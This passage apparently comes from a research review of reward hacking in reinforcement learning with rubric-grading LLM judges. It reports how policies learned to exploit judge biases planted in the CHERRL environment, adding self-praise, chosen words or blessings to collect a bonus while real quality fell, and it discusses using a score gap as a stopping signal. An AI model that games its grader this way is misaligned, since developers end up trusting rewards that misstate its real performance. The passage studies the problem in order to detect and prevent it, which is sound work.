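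With a strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but with a weak judge it stopped closing or widened again partway through, while the training judge's score kept rising. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the stronger judges' highest score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of that score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points from relying on the training judge. The gap is therefore a reliable signal of when to stop, but the benefit is modest.

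The gap also doesn't reveal padding or false claims that no criterion covers, because it follows the rubric score that a good judge would give. It might work less well with a general rubric, since four broad criteria would probably change the policy's answers much less than a list of facts would, leaving only a small gap to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues tested it only with prompt-specific rubrics.

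### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge usually has several biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with CHERRL, a test environment in which they know the bias in advance. One judge grades the answer against its rubric. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a single chosen feature, such as self-praise. They use the rubric score without the bonus as the measure of real quality.

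They planted biases toward four features: certain words, a particular output format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or to use the output format on HealthBench, perhaps because these features are rare in such answers and the policy seldom produced them by chance.

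The table shows the six successful cases. Onset is the step at which the bonus and the planted feature had both become clearly visible. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score, which is from IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the VerInstruct cases and from HealthBench for the HealthBench cases.

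| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
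| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On both datasets, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good answers, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took longest to emerge, and a developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed it. It also did the most damage, leaving both policies well below the untrained model's scores of 31.7% and 42.8%.

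Once the policy began exploiting a bias, its use of the rewarded feature grew faster if it could produce that feature easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the right words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but it produced the special format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature whose use grew slowly. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected the speed of growth.

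### Biases that work on every prompt

Although each HealthBench conversation has its own criteria, the policy learned to praise itself, which can earn the bonus on any question. Prompt-specific rubrics therefore don't stop a policy from learning a trick that works across prompts.

A general rubric could still make such a trick easier to learn. Suppose self-praise leads a judge to wrongly mark the criterion "practical and genuinely helpful" as met. With four equally weighted criteria, one sentence of self-praise would raise the reward by 0.25 on every prompt. If a criterion instead requires the answer to state a particular dose, self-praise is less likely to make the judge accept an answer that omits it. The guideline on cost that Goel and colleagues' training judge failed to enforce was also a general criterion that applied to every research plan.

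However, a lenient judge may accept answers that nearly meet many specific criteria at once. If it wrongly accepts a quarter of the points on a specific rubric, the policy gains as much reward as it would from one wrong verdict on the general rubric. The stable proportions in Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of leniency also occurs across prompts and subjects.

None of these experiments shows which effect is larger. CHERRL can't show this in its present form, because it adds a bonus to the rubric score that is the same whatever the criteria are. Researchers would have to build the bias into the verdict on each criterion, for example by instructing the judge to be more lenient when an answer praises itself. They could then train one policy on general criteria and another on specific ones, and compare how soon each begins to praise its own answers.
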